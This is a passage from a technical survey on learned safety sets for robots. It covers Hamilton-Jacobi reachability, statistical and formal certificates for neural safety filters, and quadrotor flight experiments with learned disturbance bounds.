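In these quadrotor tests, the simulated drone moves exactly as the model predicts. But Feng, Sahin and colleagues tested disturbances on other systems, including a game with four state variables in which a vehicle avoids a person who tries to collide with it. Across 20,000 runs, their method labelled 206 failing states as safe, compared with 1,569 for a grid solution from OptimizedDP. They attribute the grid's errors to numerical artefacts, and a finer grid might have removed some of them.

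In a game with ten state variables, two pursuers tried to catch an evader, which acted as the disturbance. Pursuers trained with the backward-window method caught an evader that used a standard sampling-based controller in 88% of games, while standard pursuers caught it in 36%. The trained evader escaped the standard pursuers in all 50 games. The trained policies were much stronger than the standard ones, but these results do not show that the trained policies were close to the worst case.

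The method also worked with camera-like input. A simulated race car received an overhead image of the track, with more than 16,000 numbers in total. A safety filter based on the learned value prevented all collisions in 50 trials of 40 seconds, on both the training tracks and new ones. Without the filter, the deliberately poor controller crashed in about half the trials. As with the publisher system, the number of inputs is a poor measure of how difficult the motion is, because the car has only seven state variables.

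An older test for quadrotors with disturbances measures how long a controller stays in the air, but not how accurate a safe set is. In *Learning Robust Policies via Interpretable Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Guided Disturbances*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained a policy to stabilise a quadrotor with 12 state variables. They calculated the worst disturbances in advance on a grid instead of training an adversary alongside the policy. To keep the grid manageable, they used only the three angles and the three angular velocities. They solved this smaller problem for 21 disturbance bounds, the largest twice as strong as the controls, and gradually strengthened the disturbances during training.

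The table shows the average number of time steps each policy survived, out of a maximum of 1,000. The last two rows use learned adversaries.

| Training | Grid-based disturbances | Random disturbances | Constant disturbances |
|---|---|---|---|
| With grid-based disturbances | 702 | 901 | 677 |
| Without an adversary | 287 | 968 | 638 |
| With one learned adversary | 253 | 738 | 313 |
| With several learned adversaries | 257 | 802 | 675 |

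Each number is an average of only 30 flights, and the standard deviation is above 400 in most cases because a flight tends either to crash early or to last the full time. The gap between 702 and 287 is too large to be scatter alone, but the higher-scoring policy had trained on the same kind of disturbance. The policy trained without an adversary did slightly better against random disturbances and slightly worse against constant ones, with both differences well within the scatter. The grid-based disturbances were also the worst only for the drone's orientation, because the calculation did not include gusts that push the drone sideways into a wall.

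## Statistical and formal checks of learned safe sets

Benchmark results are averages over training runs and random states, but an engineer who wants to use a particular network in a safety filter needs a bound on how much of that network's safe set is wrong. A statistical test provides such a bound by simulating flights from random states in the set. It needs no more flights for thirteen state variables than for three, but it cannot rule out a small share of unsafe states. Formal verification proves a safety condition for every state in a region. So far it works only for small systems, or for small regions around a single state.

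### Why a low training error is not enough

DeepReach's training reduces the size of the residual of the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation, regardless of its sign. Givens, Johnson and colleagues (2026) point out in *ConDR* that the sign matters. In their convention, a positive residual means the value falls even under the best control, and it pushes the learned value above the true one. A low training loss therefore does not show whether the learned border of the safe set lies inside or outside the true one.

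A limit on the largest residual would also limit how far the learned value can exceed the true value. Givens and colleagues prove that if the residual is at most δ everywhere and the learned value never exceeds the safety margin, the learned value is at most δT too high over a horizon of T seconds. A filter that accepts only states with a learned value above δT therefore excludes every unsafe state.

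The braking vehicle shows how this correction can be larger than necessary. Suppose its speed is at most 4 m/s, and the earlier estimate assumes 5 m/s² of braking instead of 4 and falls at a rate of v/5. Then δ is 0.8 m/s, and the vehicle stops within one second, so the threshold rises to 0.8 m. This moves the border at 4 m/s from 1.6 m to 2.4 m from the wall. The true border is at 2 m, so the correction is safe but twice as large as it needs to be. It applies the worst residual for the whole second, although the residual shrinks as the vehicle slows down. Jang and Xiao instead bound the overestimate at a state by the violation that accumulates along the trajectory. For the braking vehicle, this sum is 0.4 m, exactly the correction needed.

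Both arguments require a limit that holds in every state, but a finite number of samples can only estimate the largest residual. *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)* (2025) instead formally bounds the residual throughout a region and uses that bound to derive outer and inner approximations of the reachable set. Even with a formal bound, one badly learned part of the state space raises the threshold everywhere. If the vehicle's estimate also had to cover speeds up to 6 m/s, the threshold would be 1.8 m.

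ConDR trains the residual towards −ε instead of zero, with the aim of making the errors conservative. The exact solution of this shifted equation is never above the true value and at most εT below it. On four systems, the largest of which was a quadrotor with 13 state variables, ConDR labelled fewer unsafe states as safe than DeepReach did. But the trained network only approximates the shifted solution, so it also needs to be checked.

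### The zero-failure test

The simplest check ignores the equation and looks only at outcomes. Draw N states independently from the learned safe set and simulate a flight from each under the learned controller. The violation rate is the share of the set from which such flights fail. If it were above ε, each draw would miss the failing states with a probability below 1 − ε, and all N draws would miss them with a probability below (1 − ε)^N. Choose N so that

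(1 − ε)^N ≤ β

If none of the sampled flights fails, the violation rate is at most ε with confidence 1 − β, where β is the maximum probability of seeing no failures when the true rate is above ε.

Solving for N gives N ≥ ln β / ln(1 − ε). For ε = 0.01 and β = 10⁻¹⁰, this takes 2,292 samples. N grows only logarithmically as β shrinks, and the much looser β = 0.05 would still take 299. But N grows in proportion to 1/ε, so lowering ε to 0.0001 at the original β takes 230,247 samples. The formula does not include the number of state variables, so the test works for robots whose state space is too large to cover with a grid.

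### Tolerating failures and shrinking the set

When a network is trained on a hard problem, its full safe set seldom passes the check. One remedy is to raise the threshold on the learned value until no failing state in the sample lies above it. But a single failing state with a high learned value can push the threshold up far enough to exclude most of the set.

Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, count the failures instead. If k of the N flights fail, the violation rate is at most ε with confidence 1 − β as long as

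Σ (from i = 0 to k) C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)^(N−i) ≤ β

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i flights out of N. The left side is the probability of seeing k or fewer failures if the violation rate were exactly ε. With k = 0 the sum reduces to (1 − ε)^N, the zero-failure test. With 100,000 samples, ε = 0.01 and β = 10⁻¹⁰, a set passes with up to about 800 failures. A violation rate of 1% would produce 1,000 on average, and the difference of 200 is the price of the high confidence.

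The formula comes from scenario optimisation, which takes a constraint that must hold in almost all cases, enforces it only on a sample of cases, and may discard a few of them. Conformal prediction is a machine-learning method for attaching error rates to predictions. Here it scores each simulated flight by its lowest safety margin and uses the ranking of the scores to infer how often a new flight will fail. Lin and Bansal prove that both methods lead to the same bound, and so to the same certificate.

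One test of the method used three cars that must not collide, a system with nine state variables. When no failures were allowed in about 3.7 million simulated runs, the verified volume was 56%, with a violation rate of at most 0.001%. Allowing some failures raised the volume to 81% and the limit on the violation rate to 0.026%. Whether the extra volume justifies a limit 26 times higher depends on what the filter is for.

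An engineer will usually try several thresholds before one passes. Each attempt adds a chance of a false pass, but with β = 10⁻¹⁰ the combined risk over a thousand attempts is at most one in ten million. A network retrained on the failing samples, however, needs new samples for its next test, because it may have memorised the old ones.

Lin and Bansal also retrained the value function on the simulated outcomes while leaving the controller unchanged. They weighted overly cautious errors a thousandth as much as other errors, so retraining mainly corrects states wrongly classified as safe. With a maximum violation rate of 0.01%, retraining raised the verified volume for the three cars only from 78.2% to 80%. For a rocket with six state variables that had to land without entering forbidden zones, it rose from zero to 19%. The controller could already land the rocket safely from those states,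 but errors in the learned value function had prevented them from being verified.

### Verified volume at the quadrotor gate

The gate problem from the simulation benchmarks shows how much this test adds beyond an error rate. Feng, Sahin and colleagues used ε = 0.01 and β = 10⁻¹⁰ in *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*.

| Method | States labelled safe | Verified volume |
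|---|---|---|
| DeepReachMPC | 2.06% | 0% |
| ISAACS | 67.67% | 0% |
| Backward windows | 3.73% | 3.65% |

No threshold on the DeepReachMPC or ISAACS value produced a set that passed the test, even though DeepReachMPC had a low false-safe rate. A method can't score well on verified volume by labelling every state safe, because that set fails the test, or by labelling every state unsafe, because the safe set is then empty.

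The test removed only about 2% of the backward-window method's claimed set, although 3 to 4% of the states in that set had led to failure. These figures are rounded averages over five training runs, and they are consistent only if nearly every removed state was a failing one, so the errors must have lain along the set's border. The controller survived from 4.82% of all states. The verified set contains about three quarters of those, so the certificate is conservative by about a quarter relative to this controller.

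On the road blocked by a stranded vehicle, where the false-safe rate was misleading, the method failed in 286 of 100,000 runs. This is far below the limit of about 800, so its verified volume was 100% of the tested starting states. Over the whole state space, the method labelled 4.99% of the states safe but could verify only 3.76%, which left about a quarter of the claimed set unverified.

### What the statistical certificate leaves out

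Even if only 1% of the states in a learned safe set are unsafe, far more than 1% of flights can fail. Suppose the braking vehicle always flies at 4 m/s and starts up to 10 m from the wall. It needs 2 m to stop, but the learned border is at 1.95 m. The wrongly included strip is 0.05 m of 8.05 m, or 0.6% of the set. About 620 of 100,000 sampled states would fail the test, so the set would pass at ε = 0.01. But every time the task controller flies the vehicle toward the wall, a switching filter starts to brake only at 1.95 m, and the vehicle hits the wall at 0.6 m/s.

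A statistical certificate for a learned safe set holds for states drawn from the test distribution, which is usually uniform. A drone that hovers in the middle of a room might never come near a failing state, but a robot with a safety filter reaches the border of the set far more often than uniform sampling would suggest. Engineers could instead sample from the states visited in filtered flights. This would give a more relevant failure rate, but they would have to repeat the test for every new task controller.

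The certificate also depends on the simulator and the controller used in the test. If the simulated rotors respond faster than the real ones, states near the border may pass in simulation but fail in real flight. If the filter falls back on a different controller from the one tested, the measured violation rate no longer applies. The gate flights lasted one second, so the certificate doesn't cover later failures.

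Another gap is that Lin and Bansal simulate a system without disturbances and leave worst-case disturbances to future work. If the simulated flights included random wind or a learned adversary, the resulting bound on failures would hold only for that kind of wind or that adversary, and a stronger adversary might exist.

### Formal verification of barrier networks

Formal methods check every state in a region, usually to verify a neural network used as a control barrier function B. They must prove that every state with B ≥ 0 is outside the failure set, and that in each of these states some permitted control keeps B from falling faster than the rate αB. The resulting guarantee holds for all future time.

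General-purpose solvers such as dReal check a condition by searching for a state that breaks it, and verify the condition if they can prove that no such state exists. *SEEV* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2024) states that these solvers can typically handle only three state variables or small networks.

Bound propagation replaces the exact conditions with simpler but stricter ones. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) divides the state space into simplices, which generalize triangles to higher dimensions. Within each simplex, the method computes linear upper and lower bounds on the network's output and gradient, layer by layer. It bounds the robot's dynamics in the same way and combines the results. If the lower bound meets the conditions, the whole simplex passes. If even the upper bound violates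 them, the network is not a valid barrier function. Otherwise, the method splits the simplex in two along its longest edge and tries again.

On one benchmark this took 1.7 seconds, compared with 635 seconds for dReal. The hardest benchmark took 36 minutes and 3 million regions. The test systems were small. One was a cart that balances a pole, which normally has four state variables. Splitting the space into regions helps less as the dimension rises. Splitting each of twelve axes into eight parts gives 69 billion regions, which would take about a year and a half at the rate of the hardest benchmark, without counting the extra work per region.

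SEEV avoids covering the whole state space. It uses networks whose units output either zero or their input. These networks are piecewise linear, so the gradient is constant within each piece. The second condition only needs checking in the pieces that cross the border B = 0. SEEV finds one of these pieces on a line between a safe and an unsafe state, then switches one unit at a time to find neighbouring pieces until it has followed the whole border. For each piece, it tries a quick sufficient test and solves the exact problem only if that test fails. It also checks where pieces meet, because the gradient jumps there.

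The largest system that Zhang and colleagues verified has eight state variables and was designed to test scaling. Their method verified it in 22 seconds, while dReal had not finished after three hours. Verifying a six-variable model of one spacecraft approaching another took 60 seconds. Their drone example has only three variables, two for position and one for heading.

The size of the network is as much of an obstacle as the dimension. In the spacecraft problem, widening a two-layer network from 8 to 16 units raised the number of border pieces from 2,753 to 204,175. Zhang and colleagues added a training penalty that favours borders with fewer pieces, which cut the larger number to 13,930 at its strongest setting. The network for the eight-variable system has roughly a thousand weights, whereas a learned quadrotor value function of a few megabytes has around a million. The method also can't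 verify DeepReach's sine networks, because they are not piecewise linear.

Without the penalty, the verified sets covered 84 to 92% of the permitted region in the drone example and almost 99% in the spacecraft example. The penalty changed this coverage by only a few per cent.

*Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) applies formal checks to learned safety values. It builds on a method that repeatedly searches for counterexamples, trains the network on them, and attempts a proof by mixed-integer programming, an exact search over the network's on-off units. The paper argues that scattered counterexamples correct the network only locally, and that exploring the failing states more systematically makes the final proof easier. The underlying method first learns a model of the controlled robot from data, so the proof covers that model and may not hold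 for the robot if the model is inaccurate.

### Certificates from a Lipschitz-continuous value

In *Certifiable Reachability Learning Using a New Lipschitz Continuous Value Function*, Li, Lee and colleagues (2024) certify a small neighbourhood of one state instead of a whole set. Their task is to reach a target without violating a constraint. Their discount γ, like that of El-Hajj and colleagues, keeps the sign of the value correct.

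This value can also be Lipschitz continuous, which means that moving the state changes the value by at most a fixed multiple of the distance moved. Let L be the largest factor by which one time step can enlarge the distance between two states. If γL is below 1, discounting shrinks differences faster than the motion enlarges them, so the value changes no more steeply than the margins do. An undiscounted value can jump where the target goes from reachable to unreachable, and networks fit jumps badly. In the experiments of Li and colleagues, training converged faster when γL was below 1.

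The certificate itself does not rely on the learned value. It takes the learned controller and simulates one flight from the current state without disturbances, recording the control inputs. It then calculates how far any other flight with the same inputs could stray, if it started within a distance r and met any disturbance up to a size d. After t steps that distance is at most

Lᵗ r + (1 + L + … + Lᵗ⁻¹) M d

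where M is the largest effect that a disturbance of size 1 can have in one step. If the margin along the simulated flight stays large enough to absorb this deviation until the robot is in the target, every state within r is safe.

The deviation grows exponentially with the horizon. With L = 1.05, r = 0.1 and no disturbance, it reaches 0.21 after 15 steps and 1.15 after 50. A slower variant loses less volume because it finds the worst flight more precisely, by solving a series of convex optimisation problems. Both ran at about 10 checks a second, with horizons of 15 steps for drones and 30 for cars.

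The computation needed for one check grows only polynomially with the number of state variables, but certifying a whole region requires checking many overlapping neighbourhoods. Covering a box one unit wide in each of twelve dimensions takes at least 750 billion balls of radius 0.1. The method is therefore more practical in flight, where it has to check only the neighbourhood of the robot's current state. Such a check also tolerates errors in the state estimate, as long as the true state lies within r of the estimate.

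Li and colleagues tested the certification method on a drone that overtakes another on the way to a gate. The model's twelve state variables are the positions and velocities of the two drones, with no orientation. Each drone can accelerate at up to 1 m/s² along each axis, which takes a tilt of about 6 degrees, so the result is little evidence of how the method would work on the full twelve-variable model of one quadrotor. In simulation with random disturbances, the learned controller succeeded from 88.9% of the states in the learned set and from all sampled states in the certified set. Two competing controllers also succeeded from 97% and 99% of the certified states, compared with 63% and 80% of the learned set, so the certified set consists largely of easy states.

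On real drones, the controller succeeded from all 50 starting states drawn from the certified set. This count excludes a few crashes that were attributed to low batteries and tracking-camera failures. By the zero-failure formula, 50 successes give 95% confidence that the violation rate is at most 5.8%, but only for flights with a full battery and working cameras. Excluding the crashes is reasonable in a test of the mathematics, but a filter in everyday use would also have to cope with weak batteries.

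### Guarantee, cost and lost volume

| Method | Guarantee | Largest system | Cost in high dimension | Volume lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical test (Lin and Bansal) | At most a share ε of the set fails, with confidence 1 − β | Quadrotor, 13 variables | Same number of samples | 2% of the claimed set at the gate, all of it for two other networks |
| Bound propagation (Vertovec and colleagues) | Every state in the set | Small benchmarks | Number of regions grows exponentially | None if the network passes |
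| Exact verification (Zhang and colleagues) | Every state in the set | 8 variables | Number of border pieces grows with dimension and network size | 1 to 16% of the permitted region |
| Trajectory certificate (Li and colleagues) | Every state near the current one, for any disturbance within the bound | Two drones, 12 variables in all | Polynomial for one state, exponential for a region | Grows with the horizon |

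For a full quadrotor model, the statistical test is the only one of these methods with a reported certificate for a whole learned set. More samples can tighten the certificate but cannot prove that every state in the set is safe. Limiting the unsafe fraction to one state in a million requires 23 million flights at β = 10⁻¹⁰. Even then, a filter that keeps returning the quadrotor to the same unsafe part of the set's boundary would fail there each time.

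A designer could use the statistical test before take-off to check whether the learned set is broadly sound, then use the trajectory certificate during the flight to check each state near the border, accounting for bounded disturbances. The certificate would have to include orientation and run faster than ten times a second. The disturbance bound would also have to cover the real drone, and neither simulated flights nor a proof about the model can establish such a bound.

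## Flight experiments with quadrotors

Only flight tests can measure how far a physical drone departs from its model. Researchers at Berkeley built quadrotors that estimate the disturbance during flight, recompute the safe set from those estimates, and retreat when the model looks wrong. Without the retreat, the drones hit the ground whenever the real disturbance exceeded the assumed bound by far enough. These safe sets had only two or three state variables, and a later flight with a learned controller used seven, whereas a full quadrotor model has 12 or 13.

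### From a fixed bound to a measured one

Jeremy Gillula placed a reinforcement-learning controller inside a safety controller derived from reachability analysis. His quadrotor had to keep a ground vehicle in its camera's view at all times. Only the limits on the vehicle's motion were known in advance. The method started with a large disturbance bound and reduced it as data came in, but it had no systematic way to handle outliers, measurement noise or states that the quadrotor had not visited.

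Akametalu, Kaynama and colleagues, in *Reachability-Based Safe Learning with Gaussian Processes*, published a statistical solution in 2014. They flew a Pelican, a research quadrotor, up and down between the floor and ceiling of a room. Their model had three state variables: altitude, vertical speed and the average speed of the rotors. With rotor speed ω, the vertical acceleration is

kω² − g + d

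where k converts rotor speed into upward acceleration, g is gravity and d is the disturbance, which stands for every force that the model leaves out. Cameras around the room tracked the drone's position, and the controller ran 30 times a second.

*A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* describes later flights by the same group, which used a simpler model with only altitude and vertical speed. To find the relation between throttle and thrust, the researchers put the drone on a scale and recorded how the reading fell as the throttle rose. An onboard controller kept the drone level and in place. A laptop ran the learning algorithm and the safety filter in MATLAB and sent commands over a wireless link. The laptop stored each safe set it computed as a table, so each check during the flight was a quick lookup.

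### Estimating the disturbance

To measure d, the program subtracts the acceleration that the model predicts from the acceleration that the drone actually had. This gives a noisy value at each state the drone has visited. A Gaussian process extends these values to all other states and attaches an uncertainty to each estimate. It assumes that similar states have similar disturbances. The assumed covariance between the disturbances at states x and x′ is

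c(x, x′) = σ² exp(−r²/2)

where σ is the typical size of the disturbance and r is the distance between the two states, in units of a characteristic length. After a single measurement d₁ at state x₁, with noise of standard deviation σₙ, the estimate at any state x has

mean = d₁ c(x, x₁)/(σ² + σₙ²)

variance = σ² − c(x, x₁)²/(σ² + σₙ²)

Suppose σ is 1 m/s², the noise is 0.3 m/s² and the characteristic length for altitude is 0.5 m. The drone measures a downward disturbance of 0.8 m/s². At the same vertical speed, the estimates at other altitudes are as follows:

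| Altitude difference | Estimated disturbance | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 m | −0.73 m/s² | −1.30 to −0.17 m/s² |
| 0.5 m | −0.45 m/s² | −2.04 to +1.15 m/s² |
| 1.5 m | −0.01 m/s² | −1.97 to +1.95 m/s² |

One measurement narrows the interval nearby but has almost no effect 1.5 m away. With many measurements, the calculation uses matrices, and doubling the number of measurements multiplies the computation by about eight. The program also refits σ, σₙ and the characteristic lengths to each new batch of data.

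A grid solver then computes the safe set, using the interval at each state as the disturbance bound there. The bound is narrow where the drone has flown often and wide elsewhere. The whole update took about two seconds for the model with two state variables. Weekly and Bayen's solver now takes 9 ms for a coarse grid with three variables, so the grid calculation would probably no longer be the slow part.

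The 95% applies to each state separately, but the safety guarantee requires the bound to hold along an entire border. If the disturbances at 25 border states were independent, the probability that all 25 intervals were correct would be only 28%. Neighbouring states have similar disturbances, so the true probability is higher, but it can still be well below 95%.

Wang, Theodorou and Egerstedt (2017), in *Safe Learning of Quadrotor Dynamics Using Barrier Certificates*, also learn quadrotor models with Gaussian processes. They enforce safety with control-barrier conditions instead of a safe set computed on a grid.

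### Detecting a wrong model in flight

The bound does not have to be correct everywhere to keep the drone safe. Akametalu and colleagues prove that, for any α ≥ 0, the drone can't leave the region where the safety value is at least α if the bound is correct at every state on the region's border and the safety controller acts there. A larger α can therefore keep the drone safe if the bound is wrong near the floor but correct higher up.

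Their filter checks each measured disturbance against the bound by calculating a reliability margin, which is 1 in the middle of the interval, 0 at either end and negative outside. When the margin falls to 0.1 or below, the filter raises α to the drone's current safety value, which excludes all states with lower values. In the example above, the interval at the measured state runs from −1.30 to −0.17 m/s². A measurement of −1.25 m/s² has a margin of 0.09, so the filter would shrink the permitted region even though the bound still holds.

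The group's later filter calculates the probability that the disturbance at the current state lies within the bound, given everything measured since the last update. This probability starts at 95% and drops to 83%, 48% or 15% if new measurements shift the estimate by one, two or three standard deviations. If it falls below a threshold set by the designer, the safety controller takes over until the probability recovers.

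Ideally, the filter would calculate the probability that the bound holds along a whole border. Numerical methods could do this efficiently for only about 25 states at a time, and even that was demanding for a flying robot. The flights therefore used the local check, which guarantees, with at least the calculated probability, only that the safety value will not fall at that moment. This check depends mainly on measurements near the current state, so it could miss a sudden change just ahead of the drone until it was too late.

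### When the bound was too narrow

Akametalu and colleagues deliberately tested a disturbance bound ten times smaller than in their earlier runs. With a standard filter that did not check the model, the drone left the computed safe set several times during a 60-second flight and hit the ground twice in a row. With the check, the filter detected almost immediately that the measured disturbance was outside the bound. The drone retreated to the state with the highest computed safety value and stayed there until the program had computed a new model. It didn't crash, although the theorem did not cover this retreat because the bound was wrong throughout the state space.

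A disturbance bound learned from data can also be too narrow. In one flight described in *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, a Pelican started with a bound of ±1.5 m/s² and recomputed it after ten seconds. The new bound relied on too little data and was too narrow, which made the new safe set too large. Soon afterwards, the measured disturbance repeatedly approached the edge of the new bound, and each time the safety controller took over and kept the drone away from the ground. After 20 seconds of data, the program computed a third safe set, between the first two in size, and low confidence caused no further interventions.

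Wind caused the most realistic failure. A Hummingbird, which is lighter than the Pelican and more sensitive to wind, flew slowly up and down with a bound of ±2 m/s² on the model's errors. The errors stayed well within this bound until the researchers switched on a fan on the floor after 45 seconds. The drone hit the ground repeatedly without the in-flight check, but with the check it detected the mismatch near the floor and stayed out of the affected region for the rest of the flight.

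The fan blew mainly sideways, but the model covered only vertical motion. The drone's onboard controller had to use more of the available control effort to hold position, which disturbed the vertical motion. The disturbance therefore came partly from variables the model had left out. The fan's effect also grew gradually as the drone descended, which probably gave the check time to react.

### When the bound was too wide

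A wide bound makes the safety controller intervene in states where the learner could have flown safely. In one of the group's tests, a Pelican drone started in mid-air with an untrained controller and a bound of ±1.5 m/s². The drone was supposed to alternate between altitudes of 1.5 m and 0.1 m. The learning controller cut the thrust, and the drone fell until the safety controller commanded full power and stopped it just above the floor.

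For the next few seconds, control switched rapidly between the two controllers at the border of the safe set. The learning algorithm improves by observing the results of its own commands, so it learned little while the safety controller was flying. After about 40 seconds the quadrotor climbed away from the border, and after 60 seconds it was roughly following the commanded altitudes. The filter let the algorithm learn without a crash, but its interventions slowed the learning.

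Some of this caution was unnecessary. In the flight where the bound started at ±1.5 m/s² and was then updated, the drone eventually flew outside its original safe set but never left the larger set that the program had computed by the end.

Another way to reduce interventions is to teach the learner where the border is. Akametalu and colleagues added a penalty to the learning objective that grows without limit as the safety value approaches the border. They tested it in simulation on a cart that had to swing up a pole without leaving its track. With the penalty, the learner finished the task sooner and needed the safety controller less often. They did not test the penalty in their flights, which focused on wrong disturbance models.

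These results all come from one displayed flight per condition. The collisions show that an unchecked model can fail, but the successful flights are too few to establish how reliable the check is. After one success, the zero-failure formula gives 95% confidence only that the failure rate is at most 95%.

### The Crazyflie with a learned tracking controller

*A Classification-based Approach for Approximate Reachability* (Rubies-Royo, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2018) replaced the grid with small neural networks. Like the backward-window method, it uses only the maximum and minimum of each control input, so choosing each input becomes a binary classification problem.

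Training works backwards from the end of the horizon. At each time step, the program draws random states (200,000 for the larger systems) and simulates one step with each input at both extremes. The networks already trained for later steps control the rest of the simulated flight. The program then trains a new network for each input to predict which extreme gave the better result, and does the same for the disturbance.

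The networks took about an hour on a desktop computer for models with six or seven variables. For a simulated vehicle with four variables, they took 30 minutes, while a fine grid took three days. With two variables, the grid took 20 seconds and the networks took ten minutes.

Rubies-Royo and colleagues used the method to train the tracking controller for FaSTrack. In FaSTrack, a drone follows an imaginary point, and the planner enlarges obstacles by the largest possible distance between the drone and that point. The state consisted of the drone's three velocities, its yaw angle and its position relative to the point. A Crazyflie 2.0, a very small quadrotor, then flew around spherical obstacles in a motion-capture room and stayed well within the computed tracking error bound throughout the flight shown.

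That error bound was conservative. The point could move at up to 0.25 m/s along each axis, and the disturbance could add another 0.25 m/s. The drone could tilt by at most 0.1 radians, which gives a horizontal acceleration of 0.98 m/s². With w = 0.5 m/s, the formula w²/a from the earlier FaSTrack example gives a maximum error of 25 cm along each horizontal axis. Without the disturbance, the maximum would be about 6 cm. These figures ignore yaw, but they show how much of the extra clearance around obstacles comes from allowing for the worst disturbance.

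Even so, the bound for this flight was not guaranteed to hold, because Rubies-Royo and colleagues learned the disturbance as well as the controller. If the calculation uses the true worst disturbance, a learned controller's mistakes can only make the computed error larger, which is safe. But a learned disturbance may be weaker than the worst one, which can make the bound too small. In a six-variable model simple enough to solve on a grid, the learned disturbance gave nearly the same bound as the optimal one. This makes a large error in the seven-variable bound less likely but does not rule it out.

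### Comparison with the full state

The table lists the flights by the number of variables in the safe set or tracking-error calculation.

| Source | State variables | Task | Computation | Failures in the displayed flights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* | 2 | Learn to follow altitude commands | Laptop, wireless link | Repeated ground strikes without the in-flight check |
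| Akametalu and colleagues | 3 | Follow altitude commands | MATLAB during the test | Two ground collisions without the in-flight check |
| Rubies-Royo and colleagues | 7 | Fly around obstacles | Trained beforehand on a desktop computer | None |

The two-variable model leaves out ten of the usual twelve variables. The Crazyflie model leaves out only roll, pitch and the angular velocities, because it assumes that the drone reaches any commanded tilt instantly. This assumption is more accurate for gentle flight, with tilts of up to 0.1 radians, than for an emergency manoeuvre.

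The usual twelve-variable quadrotor model does not include rotor speed, the third variable in the 2014 flights. Adding a separate speed for each rotor would bring the full model to 16 variables. Ganai and colleagues list the 2014 work as four-dimensional, but that figure matches the simulated cart and pole, not the drone.

The learned safe set that Li and colleagues tested in flight has twelve variables, but these describe two drones and leave out orientation. So none of the flights described here used a safe set over the full state of a single quadrotor.

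### Faster updates for more variables

Shih and colleagues tried to extend in-flight updates to larger models, but tested their method only in simulation. Their quadrotor model has eight state variables and an uncertain mass. Before the flight, reinforcement learning trains a fallback policy that takes the state and the mass as inputs. During the flight, a regression estimates the mass from the drone's motion. The filter then simulates the fallback policy from the current state for a range of plausible masses and uses the lowest margin as the safety value. If the value is too low, the fallback policy takes over.

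Each update took 0.10 seconds. Shih and colleagues compare their computing times with the two seconds of the earlier Berkeley flights, but the older method recomputed the safety value for every state on the grid, while the new one evaluates only the current state. This is enough for a filter, but it must be repeated at every control step. At ten updates a second, a drone flying at 4 m/s moves 40 cm between checks.

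In the hardest quadrotor test, the drone started 5 to 10 cm above a box and the task controller pushed it downwards. Over 200 trials, the drone avoided the box 95% of the time with the updated filter and 85% of the time with a filter that assumed a fixed, incorrect mass. From random starting states, both filters succeeded in at least 98.5% of trials. The updates therefore helped mainly near the obstacle, where an error in the mass matters most.

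The method updates only the parameters the designer has chosen, in this case the mass. It can detect a heavier payload, but it has no parameter for a gust or airflow near a wall. A Gaussian process can represent forces of unknown origin, but it needs enough flight data from the relevant states.

### Where the model and the drone differ

These studies measured only one source of mismatch separately, motor lag. Akametalu and colleagues found a time constant of 0.15 seconds, which is how long the rotors take to close about 63% of the gap to a newly commanded speed.

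Suppose a drone with a maximum thrust of twice its weight is sinking at a steady 2 m/s when its controller commands full thrust. If the rotors responded instantly, the drone would stop within 20 cm. With the measured lag, and thrust proportional to the square of rotor speed, it needs 43 cm. A model that omits rotor speed would need a disturbance bound of about 5 m/s² to cover this difference, which is more than half of the drone's maximum deceleration.

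The model used in the later Berkeley flights left out rotor speed. The Pelican quadrotor still stopped in time after its initial fall, so its thrust and the disturbance bound provided enough margin in that case. But rotor lag also depends on recent commands, so a disturbance estimate based only on altitude and vertical speed can't fully represent it.

Airflow near surfaces is easier to include. A quadrotor close to the floor gains lift because its rotors push air against the ground. In slides on the Berkeley work, Akametalu (2017) lists this ground effect as a disturbance, along with uncertain payload and nonlinearities. Ground effect depends strongly on altitude, so a Gaussian process can learn it from low flights. But the Berkeley experiments measured only the total unexplained vertical force, so they don't show how much came from ground effect.

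A weak battery is harder to cover with a fixed disturbance bound because the lost thrust grows with the commanded thrust. If the battery delivers 10% less thrust than expected, a drone with a maximum thrust of twice its weight loses about 1 m/s² of upward acceleration in hover and about 2 m/s² at full thrust. A bound of ±1.5 m/s² would cover the loss in hover but not in an emergency stop at full thrust. A heavy payload has a similar effect. Data from gentle flight can therefore produce a bound that fails when the safety controller commands full thrust.

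The Berkeley method assumes that the disturbance depends on the state, not the command. Shih and colleagues object that this assumption fails for common robots such as manipulator arms. *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* suggests adding time as an input to the Gaussian process, so that recent measurements count for more. This would help the model follow a slowly draining battery but would not capture the difference between hovering and full thrust. None of the three sets of flights in the table isolated the effect of battery voltage.

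Errors in the measured position affect both the filter and the disturbance estimate. Calculating acceleration from positions requires taking differences twice, which greatly amplifies noise. If each altitude reading has an independent error of 1 mm, the acceleration calculated from three successive readings at 30 Hz has an error of about 2.2 m/s², which exceeds the ±1.5 m/s² bound. Averaging more readings reduces the noise but delays the detection of a real change. An accelerometer avoids the double difference, but it has a bias and picks up vibration from the rotors.

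All the flights in the table relied on motion-capture cameras, which are much more accurate than the cameras or satellite receivers that drones normally carry. As a result, none of the flights tested a safety filter under ordinary positioning errors. A drone flying outdoors would have to allow for those errors in its safe set and learn the disturbance acting on it from much noisier data.

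## Experiments on physical humanoids, quadrupeds, hands and cars

Quadrotor flights under motion-capture cameras show that a safe set can fail on the real machine, but they do not establish how often. Tests on other robots are more quantitative. A learned monitor on a walking humanoid missed about a fifth of the states that led to a loss of balance, compared with almost none in simulation. A model car completed ten laps without a collision, at little more than walking pace. A robot hand dropped a quarter as many objects with a learned filter as without it, but that filter does not compute a safe set.

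### Learning from windows of random length

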